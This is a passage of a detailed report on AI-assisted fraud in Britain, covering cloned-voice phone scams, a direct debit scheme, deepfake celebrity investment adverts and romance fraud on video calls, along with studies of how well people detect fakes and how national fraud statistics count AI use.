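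The Tom's Guide reporter, Amanda Caswell, also thought her experience was "largely a web problem rather than an AI problem". She had ordered a swimsuit and shorts from what she took to be the brand's official site, at a 50% discount that did not strike her as suspicious. She was using ChatGPT to avoid opening a dozen browser tabs, so she skipped the comparison that might have exposed the fake. When nothing arrived, she contacted the real company, which had no record of her order.

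## Cloned voices on the telephone

NTS has warned about two ways fraudsters use cloned voices on the telephone. They may imitate someone the victim trusts, such as a daughter in trouble, or they may imitate the victim to convince a company that its customer has agreed to a payment. The best-known calls from fake relatives took place in the United States, and the British material on them is mostly warnings. The payment scam was identified in Britain, but NTS has published few details of it.

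### How a model copies a voice

A voice-cloning model first learns from recordings of many speakers. *When voices can be cloned*, a study of singers and AI audio, mentions a research system that learned from 44,000 hours of material, which would take about five years to play. From such recordings, a model learns how voices differ and what speakers have in common, such as how written words turn into sounds and where people pause.

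To copy a new voice, a part of the model called the encoder turns a recording of the person into a description of the voice, in effect a list of numbers. A second part, the decoder, then produces speech that fits both the description and whatever text it receives, as *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains. The decoder can also apply the description to a recording of somebody else, which keeps the words but changes the voice. The list can be quite short. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) looked for similar-sounding speakers for an experiment using software that described each voice with 192 numbers.

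A few seconds of speech can be enough to clone a voice because the model has already been trained on English speech. The recording only has to show how this person differs from other speakers, and it need not include any words the clone will say. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) gave the amount needed as a few seconds to several minutes for a voice that was not in the model's training data.

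A longer recording usually gives a closer copy. A short one may not include the person's laugh or the way they sound when frightened, so the model has to base those sounds on other people's voices. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio gave an "85 % voice match". That figure measures similarity to the original speaker, not the share of listeners the clone would fool.

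The telephone limits quality further. A traditional line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, and mobile and internet calls compress the sound. Real and cloned voices both lose detail as a result, and people are used to their relatives sounding slightly odd on the phone. A poor line may therefore help the fraudster by hiding faults that a listener might notice in a clean recording.

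Some differences between real and cloned speech survive compression. In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), a study of professional voice actors, software distinguished real from synthetic speech with 86% accuracy using one voice-recognition model and 73% using another. After the researchers removed everything above 7,000 hertz and compressed the files, accuracy hardly changed, at 87% and 70%. However, 7,000 hertz is roughly the range of a high-definition mobile call, about double that of an old landline, and the researchers did not send the recordings through a phone network.

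A caller using a cloned voice also has to hold a conversation. Henry Ajder, a deepfake specialist, told CNN that sophisticated attackers could use text-to-speech or "voice skinning", which changes the caller's own voice as they talk. Text-to-speech can leave awkward gaps because it needs the words before it can speak them. Fraudsters can avoid the difficulty by having the "relative" speak for a few seconds and then passing the phone to someone else.

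### Relatives, banks and police officers

Scam calls from a supposed relative in trouble usually follow the same pattern as the one Sharon Brightwell of Hillsborough County, Florida, received on 12 July 2025. She heard what she took to be her daughter April, crying and saying she had been arrested after a car crash in which a pregnant woman was badly hurt. A man claiming to be a lawyer then came on the line and asked for $15,000 in bail, according to *Florida Woman Loses $15K to AI Voice Scam Mimicking Daughter in Distress* (Truță, 2025). Brightwell lost the money. The Nightly's article *Sharon Brightwell* reports that she discovered the truth when her grandson got the real April on the phone.

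Two more American cases come from 2026. In The Standard's *20 minutes of terror AI boosts US voice impersonation scams*, Liz Benz of Buffalo describes a call from an unknown number in which she heard her 16-year-old son crying for help and was told that his friend had been shot dead. She still believes the voice was his, down to the tone and rhythm. IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Woman Heard Daughter Sobbing 'Mom' on the Phone* (2026) reports that a woman heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing and avoided losing $25,000 by ringing her actual daughter.

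It is hard to know how many such calls involve a clone. Brightwell's daughter April wrote that the voice sounded "exactly like" her, but the family only suspects that the callers copied it from her social media videos. People rarely record these calls, so experts usually have nothing to examine. The scam is also older than voice cloning. A caller can sob "Mum, it's me" and wait for the victim to supply a name. Crying makes any voice harder to recognise, so some people who are sure they heard a clone may have heard an actor.

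Comparable British cases are hard to find. Friends Against Scams describes a scam in which a daughter's voice asks for money and secrecy, and another in which the voice screams while someone demands payment for her safe return, but it names no victims. Kent Police's alert, *Increasing us of Voice Cloning to commit Fraud*, also names no victims and relies on a survey in which 28% of UK adults said that an AI voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year.

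That would be around 15 million people, which is difficult to believe. Respondents could report only the clones they had noticed or suspected, so the survey would have missed anyone who was completely fooled. It may also have counted robotic sales calls and other calls that just sounded artificial.

In the "Hi Mum" scam, a fraudster on WhatsApp poses as a son or daughter with a new number. DailyAI's *WhatsApp Warning* (2025) reports 506 cases and losses of £490,606 in the first months of 2025, or about £970 per case. These figures count WhatsApp scams, and the ordinary version of this scam needs only a typed message, although the headline attributes the whole sum to AI. Some fraudsters may well add a cloned voice note, as DailyAI reports, but the totals don't count those cases separately.

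In its fraud assessment for 2025, the National Assessment Centre, part of the National Crime Agency, called it "almost certain" that criminals would increasingly use voice cloning and other generative AI. This forecast is reasonable, since British families post the same kinds of videos as American ones and the tools work equally well on both. Someone in Britain has very likely already received a call using a cloned voice.

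Fraudsters who pose as bank staff or police officers have less use for a cloned voice, because the victim does not know what the real person sounds like. Friends Against Scams describes callers who sound professional, fake the organisation's number on the victim's screen, and say the victim must move money to a "safe account". In *How to spot a police impersonation scam*, Ramsey (2026) warned at the end of September about cold callers who pose as police officers to steal money and personal details.

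In a British case described by Age UK, a woman believed she was helping the police and feared for her family's safety. She made several trips to bank branches, then handed £15,000 to a man who came to her home and gave an agreed password. The charity's East Sussex branch took up her case, and her bank refunded the full amount. Copying a particular person's voice would add little to a fraud like this, which needs a persuasive caller and an accomplice at the door.

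### Whether listeners can tell

Friends Against Scams tells the public that even careful listeners cannot reliably distinguish a cloned voice from a real one. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 mostly support this, but none reproduced a call from a listener's own child.

Barrington and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans from each speaker's answers to just two prompts. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and, without mentioning AI, asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same" for 83% of the pairs. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices. Listeners could therefore usually tell similar voices apart, and the clones had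 captured most of what makes a voice recognisable.

Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that UK listeners did little better than chance at telling cloned voices from real ones. Its three experiments, run in October 2024, each involved 50 native English speakers living in the UK and used clones made from about four minutes of speech per person. In the experiment that mixed 40 clones with 40 real voices, listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. They were right about 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

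Another of the experiments added 40 AI voices that did not copy a real person. Listeners judged 39% of these to be human, compared with 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices. The clones may have been more convincing than the Berkeley ones because the samples were longer. The researchers also edited breaths and background noise out of every recording, including the real ones, which removed some possible clues.

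Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, reused these recordings with 172 people aged 18 to 30. The conditions should have favoured these young listeners, who reported no hearing problems, were told to wear headphones and knew that some voices were fake. They were right 54% of the time. They were almost as confident when they were wrong (3.74 on a five-point scale) as when they were right (3.83), so a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have judged a voice correctly.

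Listeners who paid attention to breathing did slightly better in that study, even though the breaths had been edited out. In the Berkeley experiment, the weakest listeners relied on breathing as much as on intonation. Breathing is therefore probably not worth teaching as a clue.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the situation of a scam call. The researchers played 22 Americans 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, each the opening of a bank, tax, lottery or prize scam. Half the clips used AI voices. Listeners identified 37.5% of the clips correctly, with "unsure" answers counted as wrong. The researchers describe this result as worse than chance, but 50% is not a fair benchmark when listeners can answer "unsure". The group was also small, and the AI voices were generic.

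Many participants gave an "um", a pause or a stumble as their reason for thinking a voice was human, but the researchers had written the same stumbles into the AI and human versions. The nine of the 22 participants who had previously taken part in a cybersecurity awareness programme got an average of 9.6 clips wrong, compared with 10 for the whole group.

People's accuracy at detecting synthetic speech varies a good deal with the task. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), a large share of studies found accuracy between 60% and 80%. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites one in which 529 English and Mandarin speakers were right 73% of the time, but Barrington and colleagues note that such earlier studies did not use the best commercial tools. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), listeners correctly identified fully synthetic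 speech only 8.3% of the time, but their task was harder because half of the recordings mixed real and synthetic speech.

A mother knows her son's voice far better than any of these volunteers knew the voices they heard, which might protect her. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of their own voice and a friend's. They tended to find the clones no more trustworthy or attractive than real recordings, and often less so, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. People who know a voice seem to notice when a copy is slightly off, but the study did not ask anyone to spot a fake. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, listeners who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognised it as a clone in only 37% of cases.

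Volunteers in most of these experiments were listening for fakes, whereas a frightened parent on a real call is thinking about the supposed accident. Barrington and colleagues therefore expect people to be worse at spotting cloned voices outside the laboratory.

People may find it easier to detect a cloned voice in a longer conversation. In a small follow-up with 30 people, the Berkeley researchers found a typical accuracy of 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers could not separate the effect of length from that of scripting. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions.

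NTS says that the cloned-voice scam it found in Britain appears to target older people, but the evidence on age is mixed. Older participants in *VoiceMorph* (2025) accepted more heavily altered versions of their own voice as theirs than younger participants did, though the statistical support was borderline. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of listeners' age. Training may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a short course of training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners better at identifying those voices.

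### The survey call and the direct debit

In the scam that National Trading Standards announced in February 2026, the victim never has to hear a cloned voice. The clone is of the victim, and somebody else hears it. British companies can set up a direct debit over the phone without a signature. The company sends the instruction to the customer's bank, which normally pays without contacting the customer. NTS describes a fraud that exploits this arrangement, and its account breaks down into five steps:

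1. A caller invites the victim to take part in a "lifestyle survey" and asks about their health, finances and personal life. The caller deceives the victim about the purpose of the call.
2. Criminals produce a clone of the victim's voice. They deceive nobody at this point, and the victim has no way of knowing about it.
3. The details appear to pass to other criminal groups, perhaps for money. NTS is tentative about this step.
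4. The clone "agrees" to a direct debit. This deceives a business or payment provider, which believes that it has the customer's consent.
5. The bank pays out on an instruction that looks normal. The victim, who often does not notice, loses the money.

The February announcement is vague about how criminals clone the voices. NTS wrote that they use "this data", meaning the survey answers, to develop the clones, but written answers cannot reproduce a voice. According to a later factsheet from Friends Against Scams, the NTS Scams Team has seen survey calls used to record people's voices as well as to collect their details. A chatty survey would suit this purpose, since it can keep someone talking for several minutes.

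The reason for cloning a voice in the fourth step is less clear. An insurance company employee who sets up direct debits does not know what the customer sounds like, so a fraudster with the right name, address and account number might succeed without a clone. A clone would help a young man pass as a woman of 80, and it would leave a recording that sounds like the customer, which a company might accept as proof of consent if she later complained. Alternatively, the company collecting the money may itself be dishonest and use the fake consent to satisfy its payment provider. NTS's description would fit any of these possibilities, which differ in who should have caught the fraud.

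Cloning is more clearly necessary where a bank uses software to check a caller's voice against a stored sample. Friends Against Scams warns that criminals can use a clone to pass this kind of voice recognition in telephone banking. Reports of this go back to at least 2023, according to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection*. NTS has not said that the survey scam works this way.

The announcement refers to "new evidence" but does not describe it. NTS does not give the number of confirmed victims, the sums taken, or the names of any businesses that accepted a cloned voice. It also does not explain how investigators established that the voices were cloned. A report by The Independent, *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* (Ramsey), and *Warnings of new scam that uses an AI clone* (Coyle, 2026) all repeat the account without adding a victim's case.

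NTS may have good reasons to withhold details of an active investigation, and the sequence it describes is specific enough to suggest that its staff have seen real cases. But the published evidence does not show whether the scam has affected a dozen people or many thousands. Victims who notice a payment have a strong claim to their money back under the Direct Debit Guarantee, the banks' promise to refund payments taken in error.

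### Operation Derdap and scam calls in general

NTS announced the cloning scam together with results from Operation Derdap, its work against the call centres behind nuisance and scam calls. The operation began in 2022, when NTS found that cold callers were pressing people into giving up financial and personal details and that criminals were then taking continuous payments from their accounts. That was a year before what *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* calls "dramatic breakthroughs" in voice synthesis. The core of the direct debit scam therefore existed before cheap voice cloning, and only the fake consent appears to be new.

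In the six months before the announcement, NTS blocked nearly 21 million scam calls and shut down 2,000 phone numbers. These figures cover scam calls of all kinds. NTS does not say how many were lifestyle surveys or whether any led to a cloned voice.

NTS describes only one case in detail, which involves calls about loft insulation. In July 2025 its investigators looked at the month's 500 most troublesome numbers, as recorded by trueCall, which monitors about 10,000 call-blocking devices in British homes. They found 78 new numbers that all led to one American internet phone provider. NTS traced 300 million loft insulation calls since February 2025 to this provider, or roughly ten for every household in the country. Nine in ten of the people called had registered with the Telephone Preference Service, which is supposed to stop unwanted marketing calls.

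The callers told homeowners that they qualified for free or government-backed insulation checks. Agents then visited and charged inflated prices for the work. Later, callers falsely warned the victims that the new insulation was unsafe and that they must pay again to have it removed. The provider ended the criminals' contract, and NTS alerted other phone companies in case the group tried to get numbers elsewhere.

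These callers worked from call centres in India and used what NTS calls "avatar software" to play pre-recorded clips with British accents, so that victims thought they were talking to someone in Britain. The voices did not imitate anyone the victims knew, and NTS does not say whether AI produced them. A reader who sees this case under a headline about cloned voices could easily mistake it for an example of cloning.

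NTS estimates that it prevented 43 million calls from this provider over three months in 2025. It does not explain how this fits with a total of 21 million calls blocked across the whole operation in six months. The periods may differ, or the larger number may include calls the group would have made if it had kept its phone lines.

The announcement also includes results from the Censuswide survey of October 2025, in which UK adults reported an average of seven scam calls or texts a month. About 21% received them most days and 9% every day. The 9% who get at least one a day would account for more than a third of the average, so a typical adult probably receives fewer than seven. The published questions cover texts as well as calls, and none is about cloned voices.

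Taken at face value, seven calls and texts a month for each of 55 million adults is about 2.3 billion in six months. The 21 million calls that NTS blocked equal about 1% of that. Blocking may still be worthwhile, especially if it protects people whose numbers are on many criminals' lists, but most scam calls evidently get through. The *NTS business plan 2026-27* commits the Scams Team to more work against fraudulent call centres.

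## Fake videos of famous people and of strangers

Most published British cases of fake-video fraud are of two kinds. In one, an advert shows a fake video of a famous person recommending an investment. In the other, a stranger uses a false face on video calls to keep up an online romance. The adverts are better documented because anyone who sees one can save a copy.

### How the videos are made

A fraudster can make Martin Lewis, Britain's best-known consumer finance journalist, appear to praise an investment by altering a real interview. Lip-sync software, trained on many hours of people talking to match mouth shapes to sounds, redraws the mouth and jaw in each frame to fit a new soundtrack, normally in a cloned voice. The studio, clothes and gestures stay as they were filmed. The technique suits celebrities because there is so much footage of them. In an article copied in the AI Incident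 Database, Which? said it believed scammers had made a video of Sir Keir Starmer, prime minister when it appeared, by altering a genuine interview. In *Social media deepfakes promote sham Quantum AI investment scheme* (early 2026), Ramsey traced a scam video of the influencer Andrew Tate to several genuine clips.

Face-swapping software puts one person's face over another's and keeps the original movements. It often relies on models that are good at separating the features of a picture, as Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is this real?* One part of the model reduces the fraudster's face to a description of its pose and expression, and another part draws a chosen person's face from that description. On a live call, the software has to do this roughly 25 times a second. The lips match the words because the fraudster is speaking them, but the voice remains the fraudster's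 unless other software changes it. Face-swapping suits romance fraud, in which the victim expects to see and talk to someone.

Software can also generate a whole scene. It is trained on a huge collection of videos with descriptions, and it usually starts from random noise, which it cleans up step by step into a clip that fits a written request. It can also animate the person in a single photograph. Fraudsters can use it to produce people who do not exist, such as happy customers or shop staff. The account that posted the Tate video also posted clips, apparently entirely AI-generated, about someone who had made $80,000 in a week.

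### The "Quantum AI" adverts

"Quantum AI" is a sham investment platform that supposedly uses AI to trade for customers. It has no connection with Google's quantum computing project of the same name. In *We exposed a global AI scam*, Ramsey describes 25 adverts for the platform that appeared in her social media feeds in 2024. In them, Lewis, David Beckham, Elon Musk, Richard Branson and several BBC journalists seemed to recommend it. The adverts led to 24 websites, most of which imitated news organisations such as the BBC and the Daily Mirror.

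The scheme was still running in October 2025, when Which?'s *Big Tech failing to protect millions* reported eight more videos on YouTube. A fake Starmer gave the impression that the investment was government-backed and almost risk-free. In a separate video, a fake Lewis agreed with him and said the platform was "helping thousands earn daily income starting from just a £200 deposit". A viewer who distrusts politicians may well trust Lewis, and anyone who sees both videos may take the second as independent confirmation of the first. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, had published a warning about Quantum AI five months earlier.

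Early in 2026, Ramsey found five new videos on Facebook and Instagram, which 11,840 accounts had seen. The Facebook page behind them had 69 positive reviews, 64 of them posted on the same day. In the same week, Lewis warned about a fake video of an attacker assaulting his wife, the broadcaster Lara Lewington. By July he was saying "I'm losing this battle", according to IBTimes UK's *'I'm Losing This Battle'* (2026).

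The adverts are cheap to run. Cavaglieri's *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* cites 2024 research by the media research firm Fenimore Harper, which found that rogue advertisers had spent £21,000 in a month on more than 250 fake Meta adverts about Starmer. The adverts reached up to 891,834 people, at a little over 2p each. At that price, a single £200 deposit would pay to show the adverts to about 8,500 people, so the fraud can make money even if almost everyone who sees a video ignores it.

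### From the video to the blocked withdrawal

The video leads to a website with a form that asks for a name, email address and phone number. On the site Ramsey examined in 2026, visitors first had to watch another video and then check whether any "available spots" were left.

When Ramsey filled in the forms in 2024, she received dozens of calls a day. The callers wanted at least £200 to £250 immediately. She could sometimes hear other people making similar calls in the background, which suggests a call centre. Most callers used spoofed numbers, meaning they had chosen the number her phone displayed.

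Victims think they are paying into a trading account, but the bank account belongs to the fraudsters. Balaram, one of the victims Ramsey interviewed, put in $250, which appeared to double in two days. The fraudsters can display any profit they like, and a rising balance makes a larger deposit look sensible. The pressure to invest more made Balaram suspicious, and he noticed that his payment had gone to something called "Smithville International". The calls continued, and one caller told him to pay her if he wanted her to stop.

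Another victim, Robert, saw a fake Elon Musk on what looked like a breakfast show. When he wanted his earnings, the fraudsters told him to download an app and pay $400, but he refused. His bank returned one payment of £219 because it was still pending, but he lost another of £250.

Cavaglieri, describing a similar scheme, gives the fullest British account of the withdrawal stage. Karen (not her real name), a 61-year-old former police officer in Belfast, saw two adverts on Facebook on the same day in February 2025. One appeared to show Starmer and the broadcaster Piers Morgan discussing investment bonds, and the other appeared to show Lewis promoting the same bonds. She took them for news stories and left her details. Two polite and knowledgeable "bond traders" rang within days, and she paid by credit card for two investments of about $250 each.

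They told her she would have to invest a little more to withdraw even her own money. They got her to install a remote-access app, which let them see how much she had left, and then asked for another £2,000, all the money she had, before they would release anything. When one of them heard her sobbing, he told her she was just emotional and that he would help her. Her bank warned her about scams, but she sent the money.

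The fake videos led Karen to fill in the form, and the rest of the scam depended on people talking to her on the phone. She lost £2,350 in total, about 85% of it after she had tried to withdraw. She contacted the bank and the police only when the fraudster urged her to take out a loan. The bank covered her losses after Which? took up the case.

Other victims have lost far more. Love Ballymena's *Victim loses £250,000 after fake AI investment advert builds web of deception* (2026) describes a fraud that also moved from an advert to remote access and demands for further payments. Foran's *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam* (2026) reports that an 86-year-old woman in Canada put more than $900,000 into a fake cryptocurrency platform that used a deepfake of Prime Minister Mark Carney.

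Between January and mid-October 2025, 203 people reported investment scams to Which?. Those who lost money to scams they found online lost an average of £11,865. That average probably covers only about 55 people, so one man's loss of more than £162,000 would make up a quarter of their total losses. He had followed what he thought was a BBC article, and he did not mention a video in his account of the scam.

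### Ten alerts about deepfake videos

The ASA sent 169 alerts to online platforms in 2025 after reports of scam adverts. Ten of the alerts (6%) were for deepfake videos, and all ten concerned cryptocurrency scams.

The figure of ten is a poor guide to how many deepfake adverts people in Britain see. An advert enters the ASA's figures only if somebody suspects it and reports it to the ASA, which asks for links and screenshots. Viewers who believe the video have no reason to report it. By the time they discover the scam, the advert may have gone, and they are more likely to contact their bank than the ASA. The system also covers only paid-for adverts, so it leaves out ordinary YouTube posts, private messages and video calls.

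The figures from other sources are much larger, though they measure different things. Fenimore Harper's figure of 250 fake adverts covers one politician on one company's platforms in one month. The FCA counted 956 reports of investment fraud in 2025-26 that mentioned suspected AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026). That number depends on what victims suspected and is not limited to video.

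The ASA also counted deepfake videos separately from other uses of AI. It says "many more" of the scam adverts and websites it saw appeared to use AI in some form, such as fake news footage or pictures of company owners who do not exist. The low number of deepfake videos still suggests that scammers often manage without them. A photograph of a celebrity above an invented news story costs less to make and may work nearly as well.

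All ten alerts concerned cryptocurrency, but such a small sample is limited evidence that deepfake adverts rarely promote anything else. If one in five were for something else, a random ten would still all be for cryptocurrency about one time in ten. Fake videos have also promoted health products. In 2026 Which? found one in which a woman in a Boots uniform promoted an unlicensed weight-loss product, and Boots confirmed that the advert was fake. In 2025 the ASA sent more than 20 alerts about scam adverts in mobile games, many of them for weight-loss pills. These adverts used a reputable pharmacy's logo and made false references to the television programme Dragons' Den, but the ASA does not describe them as deepfakes.

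### Romance fraud on video calls

An 80-year-old woman lost £140,000 to men she had met on Facebook, her daughter, Helen, told the BBC Radio 4 programme Scam Secrets. Carter (2026) reports in *Helen links £140,000 Romance Scam to Facebook and AI deception* that the scammers used AI to alter their appearance in photographs and on video calls. The woman believed that one of the men was in a Shanghai hospital, waiting for a life-saving operation, and posted him £10,000 in cash inside a hollowed-out book. A second man then said that kidnappers would kill him unless she paid a ransom.

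Helen found out when her mother mistakenly sent her messages meant for the criminals. Her mother became more secretive afterwards and kept paying. Carter does not explain how anyone established that the scammers had used AI, or say whether they changed their faces live or played recordings. The false faces may have helped win the woman's trust, but the stories about the hospital and the kidnapping got her to pay. Romance fraudsters told stories like these long before they could fake a video call.

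A case from outside Britain provides better evidence of the technique itself. Maria, a Filipino domestic worker, thought she was in a relationship with the crown prince of Dubai, who appeared to declare his love for her on live video calls. South China Morning Post's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026) reports that a journalist from the news agency AFP watched a recording of one call. The face was lifelike but flickered. The lips matched the words, but the voice was not the prince's, as would be expected from a face swap without a cloned voice. Maria may never have heard the real prince speak.

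Fraudsters also combine romance and investment scams. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes a ring that had taken more than $46 million before Hong Kong police broke it up in October 2024. The scam began with a text from a woman who said she had added the wrong number. She later appeared on video calls with an AI-generated face and led victims to a fake cryptocurrency platform.

Live face-swapping has made video calls a less reliable way to check whether an online partner is genuine. The Chartered Trading Standards Institute's *Swipe Left on Love Bots* (2025) rightly still lists repeated excuses not to appear on camera as a warning sign, but a partner who does appear may now be a fraud too. The institute also reports that romance scams cost UK victims £99.4 million in 2024, across 9,096 reports, or about £11,000 per report. These figures include scams that did not use AI.

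### How well people detect fake video

In three tests published in 2026, people correctly judged whether a video was real or fake about six times in ten. The most recent, *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, November 2026), tested 110 people on 40 videos from each of two collections, half of them fake. Accuracy was 63% for one collection and 60% for the other. Participants learned after each answer whether the video was real, but they still got only 68% right when they judged the same videos again. The fakes came from older collections, and newer fakes would probably have been harder to spot.

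In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) compared fakes made with different techniques. An estimated 118 student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound. They spotted 52.6% of the clips that recent software had generated from scratch. They spotted 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections of altered faces, lips and talking heads.

The researchers describe 52.6% as near chance, which is slightly too harsh. The volunteers called only 24% of the genuine clips in that set fake, so they were not guessing, and their accuracy across real and generated clips was about 64%. But they called just 25% of one video generator's clips fake, almost the same rate as for genuine footage, so they evidently could not tell its output from real video. Automatic detectors trained on older fakes also did badly, with several performing close to chance.

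How often people spot a fake depends more on the quality of the software than on the technique. Volunteers caught more than 90% of the fakes from some of the older methods, but only 42% from one face-swapping method and 45% from one lip-sync method. Fraudsters can choose whichever method works best, so the average detection rates may overstate how well the public can spot their fakes.

In March 2026, Which? (2026) tested a representative sample of 514 UK adults with videos that had circulated on social media. Each person saw three videos from a set of two real and two fake ones. Which? emphasised that 70% failed to sort all three correctly, but about 88% would have failed by guessing. Its published percentages imply that people judged about 64% of the videos correctly, much like the students. Since there were only two fakes, a different pair could have given quite a different result.

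Specialists also had trouble identifying the fakes. Which? sent eight fake videos to a deepfake detection team at Kingston University, whose tools identified only three as conclusively fake. Another expert, who had time to check three of the eight, concluded that all three were fake, although the Kingston team had classified them as real.

Two smaller studies had more encouraging results. Participants caught 72% of the deepfakes in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) and 73% in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026). The second study had only 24 participants, who had to say whether the speaker was a named person. A viewer of a fake Martin Lewis video faces a similar question.

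People's confidence is as poor a guide to their accuracy with videos as it is with voices. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* felt equally sure about real and fake videos but misjudged the fakes more often. Hashmi's participants overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. In the FCA's research, 49% of UK adults thought they could tell whether AI had altered a recording of a well-known person.

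Older studies had similar results, though they varied widely. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues list earlier video experiments with accuracy from 58% to 89%, and one in which people identified only 25% of the most difficult fakes. A 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers, cited by Shykula and colleagues, found that people performed near chance. The software for making fakes has improved since those experiments, so their higher scores offer little reassurance now.

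A fake video may still influence people who know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a face-swapped video of an invented official admitting that he had taken a bribe, then asked them to rate his guilt from -3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In one experiment, viewers who had no warning gave an average rating of 2.14. Those who first read that the video was a deepfake averaged 0.62, and a comparison group that could not hear the confession averaged -0.29. The warning removed about 60% of the video's effect. Some viewers who believed the warning still relied on what the man had said.

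The official was fictional, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story, and nobody was asking them for money. But something similar seems to have happened to a 73-year-old retired psychologist in Australia, who lost $180,000 to an online partner called Melanie. He kept believing in her for months even though she had six fingers on one hand, according to CaraComp's *Australia Deepfake Romance* (2026).

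## How much British fraud involves AI

None of the main national measures of fraud records whether the criminals used AI. The nearest thing to an official count is the 956 reports the City of London Police received in 2025-26 in which the victim identified AI as a factor. The public makes about 350,000 fraud reports a year, so fewer than one in 350 identified AI. The true share must be higher, since many victims cannot tell when AI was used, but nobody has measured it.

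### What the national totals count

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates that there were 4.5 million incidents of fraud in England and Wales in the year to June 2026, up 11% on the year before. The estimate comes from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, in which interviewers ask people aged 16 and over about crimes they experienced in the previous 12 months. It includes unreported fraud and fraud that caused no financial loss, but excludes businesses and people living in care homes or student halls. Of the 4.2 million incidents the ONS estimated for the year to March 2025, about 3 million involved a loss, and victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those.

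UK Finance, the trade body for banks and other financial firms, collects its figures from its members. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives 4.06 million cases in 2025, with losses of £1.28 billion. The number of cases is close to the survey's total, but this is largely a coincidence, because UK Finance includes businesses, leaves out cases without a loss, and counts cards and accounts instead of people. If a thief uses two of one person's cards, UK Finance counts two cases.

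About 94% of UK Finance's cases are unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, usually with stolen card details. The other 248,070 cases are authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick the victim into making a bank transfer.

Some scams in the NTS warnings fit neither group, such as ghost-store purchases paid for by card. Direct debits that criminals set up with a cloned voice also seem to fall outside the figures, because UK Finance's unauthorised total covers cards, cheques and remote banking. These scams could grow a great deal without affecting the best-known figures for fraud losses.

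Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, has a much smaller total than the Crime Survey because victims have to come forward. It received 348,944 reports of fraud offences directly in the year to June 2026, up 15%. That is roughly one for every 13 incidents in the survey. It also receives cases from UK Finance and from Cifas, a fraud prevention service whose members share information. Some of the cases in Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* involve no outside criminal, such as when a customer gives false information on an application. UK Finance's referrals rose by 79% in the year, to about a million, but the ONS attributes this mainly to more engagement with UK Finance's members.

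Estimates of the money lost differ even more. According to Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*, the year's losses came to nearly £900 million. UK Finance recorded £221.5 million of investment fraud in the same year. Its figure covers bank transfers that its members have confirmed as fraud, while victims can report losses to the police however they sent the money. Some victims may also report profits that existed only on a fake trading platform. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) estimates that fraud against individuals and businesses cost the economy £14.4 billion in 2023-24.

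The Crime Survey divides fraud into four categories and UK Finance divides APP fraud into eight, but neither has a category for AI. This is reasonable, since the same investment scam can use a deepfake video or an ordinary photograph. UK Finance could in principle record AI use separately, as it does with where a scam began, but even its data on origins is becoming less complete. The origin was unknown for 4% of APP losses in 2022 and 24% in 2025. A victim who cannot say whether a scam began online or by telephone is unlikely to know whether a voice used in it was AI-generated.

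### The reports that mention AI

The City of London Police received 956 reports of fraud involving AI in 2025-26, up 395% from 193 the year before. Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud made up the largest share, and victims often described AI-generated videos of public figures. Some victims believed that criminals had used cloned voices to get past telephone banking security. Professional Adviser attributed the 956 figure to the FCA and described it as covering only investment fraud, but the police announcement covers all types of fraud.

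These sums are small compared with total British fraud losses. In a presentation, Report Fraud (2026) put total losses for 2024-25 at £2.6 billion, so victims linked about 5p in every £100 to AI that year. If the total stayed the same in 2025-26, the share rose to about 37p.

The count probably misses most of the AI that fraudsters use. Someone who bought a coat from a ghost store cannot tell whether AI wrote the sales text. Some victims will wrongly blame AI, for example for a video made with ordinary editing, but these errors are probably fewer. The published figures are consistent with victims noticing AI in one case in ten, which would put the true share of reports at just under 3%, or in one case in a hundred, which would put it at 27%.

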